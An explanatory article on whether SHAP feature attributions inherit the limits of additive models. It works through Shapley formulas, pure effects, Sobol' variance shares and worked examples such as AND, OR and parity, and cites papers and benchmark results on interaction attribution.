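# Do the limits of additive models cap the faithfulness of SHAP explanations?

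## What are additive models, feature interactions and SHAP values?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature, such as a column in a table or a patch of an image, one positive or negative number. These numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to address a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The most accurate models on large datasets, such as deep neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, are often too complicated even for experts to interpret, while a linear model is easy to interpret but may be less accurate. SHAP keeps the complicated model and provides a simple additive summary of each prediction.

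Statisticians already got the same kind of simplicity before SHAP by building the model itself as a sum. Much of the argument about SHAP depends on how closely these two uses of addition are related.

### Additive models and interactions

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An additive model is more flexible, because it allows a function of any shape in place of each weighted feature:

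f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here d is the number of features and c is a constant. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani set out the generalized additive model, or GAM, in 1990, and GAM-1 is the version in which every term depends on a single feature. Such a model is easy to inspect because a reader can plot each fᵢ as a curve and see the feature's effect across its whole range. But one feature's contribution can never depend on the value of another.

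A GAM-k relaxes that restriction by allowing terms that depend on up to k features together. A GAM-2, for example, may contain the term f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can still view as a heat map. Every function is a GAM-k when k equals d, so the label is only informative when k is small.

Our running example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, such as two fair coin flips each worth +1 or −1. Switching x₂ from −1 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 2 when x₁ is 1, but lowers it from 0 to −2 when x₁ is −1. In a GAM-1, the switch would change the output by the same amount both times, because the x₁ term cancels out of each comparison, so no choice of f₁ and f₂ can reproduce this function. A feature interaction is the part of a function's dependence on several features that no sum of functions of fewer of those features can reproduce.

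The function x₁ + x₁·x₂ can also be written as x₁·(1 + x₂), which is a single two-feature term, so the formula alone doesn't determine the interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, describe this as a known identification problem, because a model with interactions can be written as a sum in many ways. Choosing one requires a convention. The convention that connects additive models to SHAP starts from what the model would output if some of its features were missing.

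### What it means to remove a feature

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in the early 1950s, as part of cooperative game theory, as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who choose to work that day. Any such set is called a coalition, and the function v, which assigns a number to every coalition, is called the value function. To explain a prediction, we replace employees with features and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known.

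Most models have no such output because they need a value for every feature, so the analyst must decide what to put in place of the missing values.

The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, a single reference input b such as all zeros or the average of the data:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

Here x_S holds the values of the known features of the input under study, and b_rest holds the baseline's values for the other features. The choice of baseline b can be arbitrary, but it affects the scores. Chen and colleagues describe two equivalent linear models that differ only in which sex the gender column codes as zero. With an all-zeros baseline, the gender score for the same man is 0 under one coding and −10 under the other.

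Interventional SHAP averages over many baselines instead. It draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The values for the missing features all come from the same row of data, so these features keep their relations with one another and lose only their relations with the known features. The name comes from a causal reading in which the analyst sets some of the model's inputs by hand. Chen and colleagues point out that the analyst is intervening on the model's inputs, not on the things in the world that those inputs measure. Many papers call this version "marginal".

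Conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational, draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If we know only that a loan applicant has a high income, this rule fills in the savings that high earners tend to have. This keeps the inputs realistic, but the conditional distribution is hard to estimate, and correlated features can share credit even when the model uses only one of them.

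Sources differ on which of these rules defines SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then assumed that the features are independent to make the computation practical, which in effect replaces the conditional rule with the interventional one. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a catalogue of explanation methods by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, lists SHAP under both rules. It lists KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimation algorithm from the 2017 paper, under the interventional rule alone, and TreeSHAP, the variant for decision trees, under a separate rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Bordt and von Luxburg reserve the term "SHAP feature attributions" for what KernelSHAP approximates.

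A theorem about SHAP may hold for one value function and fail for another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the interventional and conditional value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. In their view, the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley-based method.

In the running example the features are independent, so the two rules give the same values. With neither feature known, the value is the average output, which is 0 because x₁ and x₁·x₂ both average to zero. With only x₁ known, the value is x₁, because x₂ averages to zero. With only x₂ known, the value is 0, because x₁ is a factor in both terms and averages to zero.

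| Known features | v(S) | At (1, 1) | At (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | x₁ + x₁·x₂ | 2 | 0 |

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Shapley's proposal amounts to paying each player the average of what that player adds. Put the features in a random order, reveal them one at a time, and record how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all orderings. Grouping the orderings by the set S that comes before i gives the usual formula:

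φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With two features there are only two orderings, so each counts for one half:

φ₁ = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = ½·x₁ + ½·(x₁ + x₁·x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂/2

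φ₂ = ½·[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({1})] = 0 + ½·x₁·x₂ = x₁·x₂/2

At the input (1, 1) the SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to the output of 2. At (1, −1) they are 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 0. The first feature is the same in both cases, but its SHAP value drops from 1.5 to 0.5 because it includes half of a product whose sign depends on x₂.

Even here, the scores depend on the removal rule. With a fixed baseline of (1, 1), the input (1, −1) gets scores of 0 and −2. Only x₂ differs from the baseline, so its score accounts for the whole drop in the model's output from 2 to 0.

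The appeal of the formula rests largely on a uniqueness result. Four axioms pin it down, and no other way of dividing up v satisfies all of them:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the total. | Σφᵢ = v(all features) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
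| Dummy | A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 |
| Linearity | The scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of properties. The first is local accuracy, which is efficiency applied to a prediction. The second is missingness, which gives a score of zero to any feature absent from the input. The third is consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its score must not fall. Symmetry must also be assumed, although Lundberg and Lee held that consistency makes it redundant. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample to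 their claim and then proves uniqueness with symmetry included. The error does not change the SHAP formula itself.

The axioms constrain the value function v, which depends only partly on the model. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) observe that every value function has its own unique Shapley value, and they conclude that uniqueness is therefore no reason to trust any particular one. The gap between v and the model is clearest with the dummy axiom, because under the conditional rule a feature that appears nowhere in the model can receive a sizeable score if it is correlated with one that does.

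The SHAP formula involves 2^d coalitions for d features, or about a million when d is 20, so software usually estimates the values by sampling or regression. Estimation errors are separate from any limit in the exact values.

### Additive in what?

Lundberg and Lee's main conceptual step was to treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. An additive feature attribution, in their definition, is an explanation of the form

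g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁·z₁ + … + φ_M·z_M

Each zᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, and M is the number of features. For SHAP, φ₀ is the average prediction. For a coalition, g therefore equals φ₀ plus the scores of the features present. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods share this form, including LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one around a single input, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network.

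The equation has the same form as a GAM-1 but different variables. A GAM-1 adds functions of the feature values and uses the same functions for every input. The explanation g adds scores for switches and holds at only one input. For the running example, g is 1.5·z₁ + 0.5·z₂ at (1, 1) and 0.5·z₁ − 0.5·z₂ at (1, −1). Because the scores can change from one input to the next and can depend on all of the features at once, the explanations match the model's output at every input, even for functions that no GAM-1 can represent. SHAP is therefore not simply a GAM-1, and the claim that it shares a GAM's limits needs an argument.

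### Pure effects

That argument runs through a decomposition that assigns an effect to every subset of features. The pure effect of a set S is what remains of v(S) after one subtracts the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. For a pair of features, the steps are:

f_∅ = v(∅)

f₁ = v({1}) − v(∅)

f₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The last line is the amount that the pair contributes beyond what its members contribute separately. The term v(∅) comes back with a plus sign because subtracting v({1}) and v({2}) has removed it twice. This is the inclusion–exclusion principle, and for a set of any size it takes the form

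f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

with the sum running over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. The sum of all 2^d pure effects is exactly f(x). Writing a function this way gives its functional ANOVA decomposition, and game theorists know the pure effects as Harsanyi dividends.

In the running example f_∅ is 0, f₁ is x₁ and f₂ is 0. The pure effect of the pair is (x₁ + x₁·x₂) − x₁ − 0 + 0, or x₁·x₂. Writing the function as x₁·(1 + x₂) changes nothing, since v depends on the function's values and not on how anyone writes them down. So the removal rule settles the identification problem. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the correspondence is exact. Every value function that meets a mild condition gives one decomposition of f, and every decomposition gives one such value function. (The condition is that v of all the features equals f(x), and that v(S) depends only on the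 features in S.)

Under the interventional rule, a model is a GAM-1 exactly when every pure effect of two or more features is zero. This equivalence holds under the conditional rule only if the features are independent.

A feature's SHAP value is its pure effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. The first feature's value, x₁ + x₁·x₂/2, is its pure effect, x₁, plus half of the interaction, x₁·x₂. The second feature has no pure effect, so its value is the other half of the interaction.

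### Four meanings of "faithful"

People on different sides of this debate mean different things by a "faithful" explanation. They use the word in at least four senses, and SHAP can satisfy one but not another.

Local accuracy is the weakest. It requires only that the scores at an input sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Exact SHAP values always satisfy it, but so do many worse explanations. At (1, 1), for example, scores of 2 and 0 also sum to the right total, as do −5 and 7.

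Coalition fidelity is a stricter standard. It measures how well the scores in a coalition, added to the starting value φ₀, predict the model's output for that coalition. This is close to what Lundberg and Lee mean by faithfulness in their account of LIME, which is the fit between the explanation model and the original model across many patterns of present and absent features. They also prove that the Shapley values minimize a particular weighted squared error over coalitions, but even the best fit can be poor. At (1, 1), for example, the scores predict an output of 1.5 when only x₁ is present and 0.5 when only x₂ is present, but the true values are 1 and 0.

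When Bordt and von Luxburg call Shapley-based explanations "completely faithful to GAMs", they are referring to recovery. An explanation has this property if its scores return the model's own component functions whenever the model has a given simple form. In a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature with weight wᵢ has the SHAP value wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which is the feature's own term shifted to average zero. Interventional SHAP also recovers each feature's curve in any GAM-1, with the same shift. The guarantee covers only models of the right form. In the running example, a plot of φ₁ against x₁ would show two scores, 1.5 and 0.5, at x₁ = 1, so φ₁ is not a function of x₁ alone.

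The most demanding meaning concerns what a reader can do with the explanation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) start from questions people ask about a model, such as whether a higher credit score would change an applicant's predicted risk of default, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. They treat each question as a hypothesis test. Some models fit one answer and some fit the other, and the reader must choose an answer using only the attribution scores. The test is good only if it works for every model under consideration.

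The running example shows how such a test can fail. At (1, 1), it and the additive function h = 1.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ both output 2 and have SHAP values of 1.5 and 0.5. Yet changing x₂ to −1 lowers the running example's output to 0 and h's only to 1. A reader who sees only the SHAP values cannot tell which drop to expect.

How many explanations the reader sees also matters. A second explanation, at (1, −1), would distinguish the two functions, since the scores there are 0.5 and −0.5 for the running example but 1.5 and −0.5 for h. Bilodeau and colleagues study a reader who has the scores at one input. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) give the reader the scores at every input that differs from the first in a single feature, so the two papers' results about "deciding questions" concern slightly different tasks.

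### The central question

This leaves the question of whether SHAP can be faithful to a model full of interactions in any sense stronger than local accuracy. A GAM-1 cannot represent such a model. SHAP values do sum to the right total at every input, but they combine up to 2^d − 1 pure effects into d scores, which is as many as 1,023 effects in ten scores for a model with ten features. Enouen and Liu hold that the limited representation power of GAMs is "the same Achilles' heel existing in SHAP". As a practical check, they propose training a GAM on the same task and being wary of SHAP wherever the GAM performs much worse than the original model. However, SHAP scores vary freely from input to input, so they may carry more information than the comparison with a GAM suggests. If so, the explanations might be good enough for the purpose at hand even when the gap in accuracy is large.

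## What does a model lose when it is restricted to additive form?

Comparing a model with a GAM-1, as Enouen and Liu suggest, tells us little until we know what even a perfect GAM-1 must miss. If the features are independent, we can calculate this exactly by dividing the variance of the model's output among its pure effects, then adding up the variance of the effects for which a GAM-1 has no term. Several steps in this calculation fail when features are correlated.

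### Splitting the variance

When the features are independent, a pure effect averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever values the others take. For any feature i in a set S, the inclusion–exclusion formula for the pure effect of S pairs each coalition T that lacks i with T ∪ {i}, and the two terms have opposite signs. Averaging v(T ∪ {i}) over feature i gives v(T), so each pair cancels. In the running example, x₁·x₂ averages to zero over either feature when the other is held fixed.

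This makes any two different pure effects uncorrelated. If S and U are different sets, one of them contains a feature that the other lacks. Average the product f_S·f_U over that feature first. One factor stays constant and the other averages to zero, so the product does too. The variance of f therefore has no cross terms:

Var(f) = Σ V_S, where V_S = Var(f_S)

The sum runs over all non-empty sets of features. Dividing V_S by Var(f) gives the Sobol' index of S. As Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, points out, the indices are never negative and they sum to 1, so each one is a share of the variance. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) gives the first few in a form that is easy to compute:

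V_i = Var(E[f | X_i])

V_ij = Var(E[f | X_i, X_j]) − V_i − V_j

The variance of x₁ + x₁·x₂ is 2, of which the first feature alone contributes 1, the second alone contributes 0 and their interaction contributes 1.

The decomposition is older than GAMs. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) credits it to Hoeffding in 1948 and Antoniadis in 1984. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990) proved a version for integrable functions and proposed a sampling algorithm to measure how sensitive a function is to any group of its variables. Hastie and Tibshirani's book on GAMs came out the same year but was about regression. Giles Hooker connected the two subjects in 2004 by using the functional ANOVA decomposition to look for additive structure in black-box models. He extended it to dependent features in 2007.

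### The best additive approximation

Let g be any GAM-1, and let a be the part of f that contains only the constant and the one-feature effects:

a = f_∅ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_d

The error f − g is then (a − g) plus all the interactions. The first piece, a − g, is a sum of one-feature functions. An interaction involves at least two features, so for any one-feature function it has a feature to spare, and averaging over the spare feature gives zero. The two pieces are therefore uncorrelated, and the mean squared error splits:

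E[(f − g)²] = E[(a − g)²] + Σ V_S over sets S of two or more features

The choice of g affects only the first term, which is zero when g equals a. So the best GAM-1 keeps the one-feature effects unchanged, and its squared error is the total variance of the interactions. Enouen and Liu state that for any chosen collection of terms, the smallest possible error is the summed variance of the terms left out.

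In the running example, the best additive model a is just x₁. It predicts 1 whenever x₁ is 1, although the true output is then either 2 or 0. Its mean squared error is 1, half the variance of the true output. The model does not include x₂ at all, even though switching x₂ changes the true output by 2 at every input.

### AND, parity and the checkerboard

Half is a middling loss. Logical rules give a wider range, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

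The AND function outputs 1 if all d of its features are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that each feature is an independent fair coin flip between 0 and 1, and write it as (1 + sᵢ)/2, where sᵢ is −1 or +1. Then

AND = (1 + s₁)·(1 + s₂)·…·(1 + s_d) / 2^d

Multiplying this out gives one product of signs for every subset of the features, each with the same coefficient of 1/2^d. These products are the pure effects. (The expansion is a Fourier transform for functions of binary inputs, and *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) sets out its link to Sobol' indices for multilinear functions in general.) All 2^d − 1 non-empty subsets therefore have equal variance, and only d of them are single features, so the best GAM-1 keeps a share of

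d / (2^d − 1)

That is 2/3 for two features, 3/7 for three and about 1% for ten. With ten features, the best GAM-1 outputs about 0.011 when the right answer is 1.

The best GAM-1 loses 99% of the variance of the ten-feature AND, but its mean squared error is below 0.001 because the AND equals 1 in only one case out of 1,024. Whether this error is negligible or a complete failure depends on how much the rare case matters. The share of variance lost also depends on the data. If each of the ten features is 1 in 99% of cases, the best GAM-1 keeps about 96% of the variance, because a single 0 makes the output 0 and two features are seldom 0 at once.

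An additive model loses more on parity, which is the product of the signs, s₁·s₂·…·s_d. For two features, the product is 1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ. If even one feature is unknown, the product is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The value function is therefore zero for every coalition except the full set, all of the variance comes from a single d-feature interaction, and the best GAM-1 is a constant.

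The checkerboard extends this to continuous features. Bordt and von Luxburg divide k axes of a unit cube into equal intervals and give neighbouring cells the values 0 and 1. They describe the result as a single interaction of k features. This is strictly true only if each axis has an even number of intervals, as on a chessboard, where half of every row is black. On a three-by-three board, the colours split five to four, and the best GAM-1 still explains a fifth of the variance.

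### Allowing larger terms

Almost the same derivation applies to a GAM-k. An interaction of more than k features always includes at least one feature that a given function of k features does not use, so the two are uncorrelated. The best GAM-k therefore keeps every pure effect of up to k features, and its unavoidable error is the variance of all the larger effects. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) uses this to interpret V_S as the drop in error from adding a function of all the features in S to a model that already has functions of every smaller subset of S. When features are independent, a model limited to a few interaction terms should therefore include those with the largest Sobol' indices.

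As k grows, the loss shrinks much faster for some functions than for others. Sobol' works through a product of eight factors, each depending on one feature. Two range from 0 to 2 and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The one-feature effects make up about 78% of the variance, and adding the pairs brings the total to about 98%. This fits a suggestion that Sobol' attributes to Herschel Rabitz, that low-order interactions have the most effect on the output of many mathematical models.

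Additive models fit logical rules poorly. For the ten-feature AND, a GAM-2 captures about 5% of the variance. Capturing more than half requires terms of up to five features, which gives the model 637 terms, and few people would call that interpretable. For parity of d features, a GAM-k with k below d captures none of the variance. *Additive models in high dimensions* (1999) likewise discusses functions of n variables whose best approximation is zero even when the model allows interactions among n − 1 of them.

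| Function | Kept by the best GAM-1 | Kept by the best GAM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁·x₂ | 50% | 100% |
| AND of two features | 67% | 100% |
| AND of three features | 43% | 86% |
| AND of ten features | 1% | 5% |
| Product of eight factors | 78% | 98% |
| Parity of two features | 0% | 100% |
| Parity of three or more features | 0% | 0% |

### Additive on which scale?

The product of eight factors is exactly additive on a log scale, apart from the isolated points where a factor is zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and each factor here depends on one feature. This complicates the table, since the 22% that a GAM-1 loses is a loss only for someone who wants to predict the product itself. Any product of positive features is also additive on a log scale. For example, length and width interact in the area of a rectangle in square metres, but doubling the width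 always adds the same amount to the logarithm of the area.

Classifiers often raise this issue because they usually add up evidence on one scale and report it on another. Many work internally with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Consider a classifier whose log-odds start at −4 and rise by 3 for each of two yes/no features that is present. The features don't interact in the log-odds, but they do in the probabilities, where the second feature raises the prediction from about 2% to 27% if the first is absent and from 27% to 88% if it is present. If both features are fair coin flips, interaction accounts for about 8% of the variance in the probability. The "generalized" in Hastie and Tibshirani's "generalized additive model" means that the model can be additive on a transformed scale.

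The AND function shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Let the log-odds be

20·(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d − d + ½)

This is a GAM-1. Its log-odds are 10 when every feature is 1 and −10 or lower otherwise, so its probabilities are within 0.0001 of the right answers. An additive model in log-odds can therefore reproduce the ten-feature AND almost perfectly, even though an additive model of the output itself explains 1% of the output's variance.

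No increasing change of scale can make parity or the running example additive, because the direction in which x₂ moves the output depends on x₁. Such a rescaling can change the size of a GAM-1's effects, but not their direction. Reversals of direction are the more serious kind of interaction because they don't depend on the units chosen for the output.

The same classifier can look additive or full of interactions depending on which output the analyst explains with SHAP. Enouen and Liu compute their explanations on log-odds or log-probabilities, and they note that SHAP is commonly applied to these outputs.

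### Limits of form and failures of training

Everything so far concerns the best possible GAM-1. A trained one may be worse, because there was too little data or the fitting procedure stopped at a poor solution. *Additive models in high dimensions* first works out the best possible approximations, then separately examines those found by a fitting program called MARS.

When a GAM-1 is trained to reproduce a model's predictions (distillation), the error formula above splits its mean squared error over the input distribution into the training shortfall, E[(a − g)²], and the variance of the interactions. If a GAM-1 distilled from the running example has an error of 1.3, better training could remove at most 0.3, because the interactions have a variance of 1.

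If a distilled GAM-1 has a small error, the interactions must be small, since their variance cannot exceed the error. A large error alone doesn't show that the interactions are large, because the GAM-1 may have fit poorly. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a different GAM architecture might have narrowed the accuracy gap in their image experiments.

With independent features, it's possible to settle the matter without training a GAM at all. The sampling method that Sobol' describes goes as follows:

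1. Draw two inputs at random.
2. Copy the value of feature i from the first input into the second.
3. Run the model on both, and repeat many times.

The two inputs have only feature i in common, so the covariance between their outputs is V_i. In the running example, sharing x₁ gives a covariance of 1 and sharing x₂ gives 0. Summing these covariances over all features and dividing by the total variance gives the largest share of the variance that any GAM-1 can capture. Each round takes one run of the model plus one more per feature, which is few compared with the 2^d coalitions in the exact SHAP formula.

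A feature's total Sobol' index, which adds up the shares of every set that contains the feature, shows which features the interactions involve. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* explains that a large gap between the total index and the feature's own share is a sign of strong interactions. In the running example, x₂ has a total index of 1/2 and an own share of 0.

Estimating individual interactions precisely is harder. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover the checkerboard's single interaction using up to a million samples for each estimate of the value function. They could measure a three-feature interaction precisely. With seven features, they could reliably detect an interaction, but a precise estimate would have required a prohibitive number of samples. Estimates from too few samples contained spurious interactions among smaller groups of features.

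## How does SHAP turn an interaction into scores for single features?

SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved. It can't leave interactions out, as a GAM-1 does, because its scores must account for the whole prediction.

### The equal-division identity

The inclusion–exclusion formula for pure effects also works in reverse. The value of any coalition T is the sum of the pure effects of all the sets inside it:

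v(T) = Σ f_S over all sets S inside T

This splits v into simple games, one for each set S. In the game for S, a coalition is worth f_S if it contains every member of S, and nothing otherwise. The Shapley axioms determine the scores in each game:

1. A feature outside S never changes the value, so the dummy axiom gives it zero.
2. The members of S are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores.
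3. Efficiency makes those scores sum to f_S, so each member gets f_S / |S|.

By linearity, the SHAP value of feature i is the sum of its scores in all these games:

φᵢ = Σ f_S / |S| over all sets S that contain i

With three features, for example, φ₁ = f₁ + f₁₂/2 + f₁₃/2 + f₁₂₃/3. The random orderings behind the Shapley formula give the same result, because when we add features one at a time, the pure effect of S appears only with the last member of S, and each member is equally likely to be last.

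The formula is much older than SHAP. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg state the formula as part of their Theorem 6, trace it to a 1997 paper by Michel Grabisch, and list three later works that rediscovered variants of it. Enouen and Liu instead credit Shapley's 1953 paper. They advise newcomers to start with this formula because it is more intuitive than the usual one.

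The identity holds for every value function, but changing the baseline can turn an interaction into a pure effect. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the whole output is an interaction if the baseline is (0, 0), and each feature scores 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0), the output is a pure effect of x₂, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients between the baseline and the input, gives the same scores for both baselines.

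Equal division also explains why SHAP plots often show different scores for the same feature value. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the SHAP values for age in a classifier that predicts income from ten features. People of the same age had different scores, scattered around an overall trend, because each score included shares of age's interactions with other features. The scatter shrank as they gave separate scores to interactions among more and more features, and it disappeared once every interaction had its own score.

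### Different functions with the same scores

The table compares three functions of two features at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of 0 for both features.

| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pure effect of each feature | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pure effect of the pair | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| SHAP value of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output after removing one feature | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

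Removing one feature cuts the output by half for the average and to 0 for the AND, but doesn't change it for the OR. A reader who sees two scores of 1/2 would expect the output to fall by half in all three cases.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the OR game to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. The players are two AI models that always give identical responses, and a coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least one of them. Each model gets a score of 1/2, although removing either one would leave the value at 1. The score is a reasonable way to split credit between identical contributors, but a poor estimate of what would be lost by removing one.

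Replacing the fixed baseline with an average over the data gives these three functions different scores, but the ambiguity remains. If both features are fair coin flips, interventional SHAP gives each feature 3/8 for the AND, 1/8 for the OR and 1/4 for the average. The scores differ because the functions have different mean outputs, which leaves different amounts to divide between the features. As in the running example, an additive function can still have the same scores as the AND. At (1, 1), ¾·x₁ + ¾·x₂ − ½ has the same output and scores as the AND, but changing x₂ to 0 takes the AND to 0 and the additive function to 1/4.

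### Important features that score zero

A feature's shares of different interactions can cancel. In x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), again with a baseline of 0, the first product is an interaction worth 1 and the second is one worth −1, so feature 1 gets ½ − ½ = 0. But if we remove feature 3, the output rises from 0 to 1, and removing feature 1 as well brings it back to 0.

An interaction can also cancel a feature's pure effect. The XOR function, x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1. At (1, 1), each feature has a pure effect of 1 and receives −1 as its half of the interaction, so both SHAP values are 0. A function that always outputs 0 has the same SHAP values, even though removing either feature from the XOR changes its output from 0 to 1.

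A feature can score zero despite appearing in several interactions, as Bordt and von Luxburg note, so the converse of the dummy axiom is false. If a forbidden feature scores zero for one applicant, an auditor can't conclude that the lender's model ignores it. Scores for other applicants may reveal the feature's role. In x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃, for example, feature 1 scores 1/2 at (1, 1, 0).

### Counting what the scores leave out

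Examples like these are common. With d features, SHAP linearly combines 2^d − 1 pure effects into d scores, so each set of scores fits a family of games with 2^d − 1 − d free dimensions. That is one dimension for two features, four for three, and 1,013 for ten.

With two features, we can write down the whole family. If v(∅) is 0, the games with scores φ₁ and φ₂ are exactly those with

v({1}) = φ₁ + t, v({2}) = φ₂ + t, v({1, 2}) = φ₁ + φ₂

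where t can be any number. The interaction in such a game is −2t, so the scores say nothing about its size or sign. When both scores are 1/2, setting t to −1/2 gives the AND, 0 gives the average and 1/2 gives the OR. The scores predict every coalition's value correctly only when t is 0, which is the additive case.

Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual Shapley values can't show whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) likewise states that these values can't be used to assess synergies or redundancies among features.

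### Is an equal split the right one?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the symmetry axiom requires equal division. The coalition values contain no reason to favour one member of an interaction over another, so an unequal split requires other information.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) divides each feature's move from the baseline to the input into small steps and treats the steps as players, so the scores depend on the model's behaviour between those two points. For x₁·x₂² + x₃, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an input of (1, 1, 1), SHAP splits the interaction between the first two features equally. Under the new method, their shares approach 1/3 and 2/3 as the steps get smaller, because the output is more sensitive to the squared feature along the way. Belahcen and Mussard call this the ground truth and describe the equal split as biased. But their ground truth is the limit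 of their own rule, so the example shows that the two rules differ but doesn't establish that SHAP is wrong.

In practice the two rules often rank features the same way. When Belahcen and Mussard explained what would turn 138 loan applicants from likely rejections into likely approvals, the rankings differed for only 17 of them. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) raises a similar objection for text, where two words such as "plot" and "fun" may contribute unequally to their joint effect on a prediction.

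Symmetry is a good reason to give features equal shares of an interaction. But it doesn't help a reader tell an AND from an OR, because SHAP loses that information when it adds the shares to the pure effects. An unequal split would lose it too. Any linear rule that returns d scores leaves at least 2^d − 1 − d dimensions undetermined.

Reporting how much the output falls when each feature is removed would distinguish the AND from the OR, but those losses don't sum to the prediction. They add up to 2 for the AND and 0 for the OR, while both functions output 1. Scores that are symmetric and sum to the prediction must divide it equally between the two features.

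### Experiments with planted interactions

The dispute over the right split also affects experiments, because a benchmark can grade a score only by comparing it with a correct answer. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that they knew exactly how each network worked. They measured the mean squared error of several explanation methods on 1,000 inputs, repeating each test five times. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, the first by regression and the second by averaging over random orderings.

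| Planted behaviour | Error of KernelSHAP | Error of Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| AND | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| OR | 0.352 | 0.010 |

Both methods are exact on the additive model and worse on the others, as we would expect from equal division. However, part of the error comes from how the benchmark defines the correct answer. It assigns the whole interaction to the weighted feature when one feature sets another's weight, and to the cancelling feature when one feature cancels another. Exact SHAP values would split the interaction equally, so they would have some error in both tests.

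When all inputs are true, the benchmark's correct answer is the same for AND and OR, with equal scores for every feature, so Sampling's low error doesn't show that its scores can distinguish the two functions. KernelSHAP's larger errors are more likely due to poor estimation than to its reliance on a linear approximation, the cause Lee and colleagues give. With enough samples, its regression returns the exact Shapley values.

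In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested SHAP on neural networks trained on artificial data with 20 features, most of them pure noise. The rank correlation between SHAP's scores and the correct ones was 0.642 on a linear task, 0.511 on a nonlinear task with few relevant features, and 0.466 on a task built from products of features. The correlations for Katakam's method were 0.707, 0.516 and 0.534.

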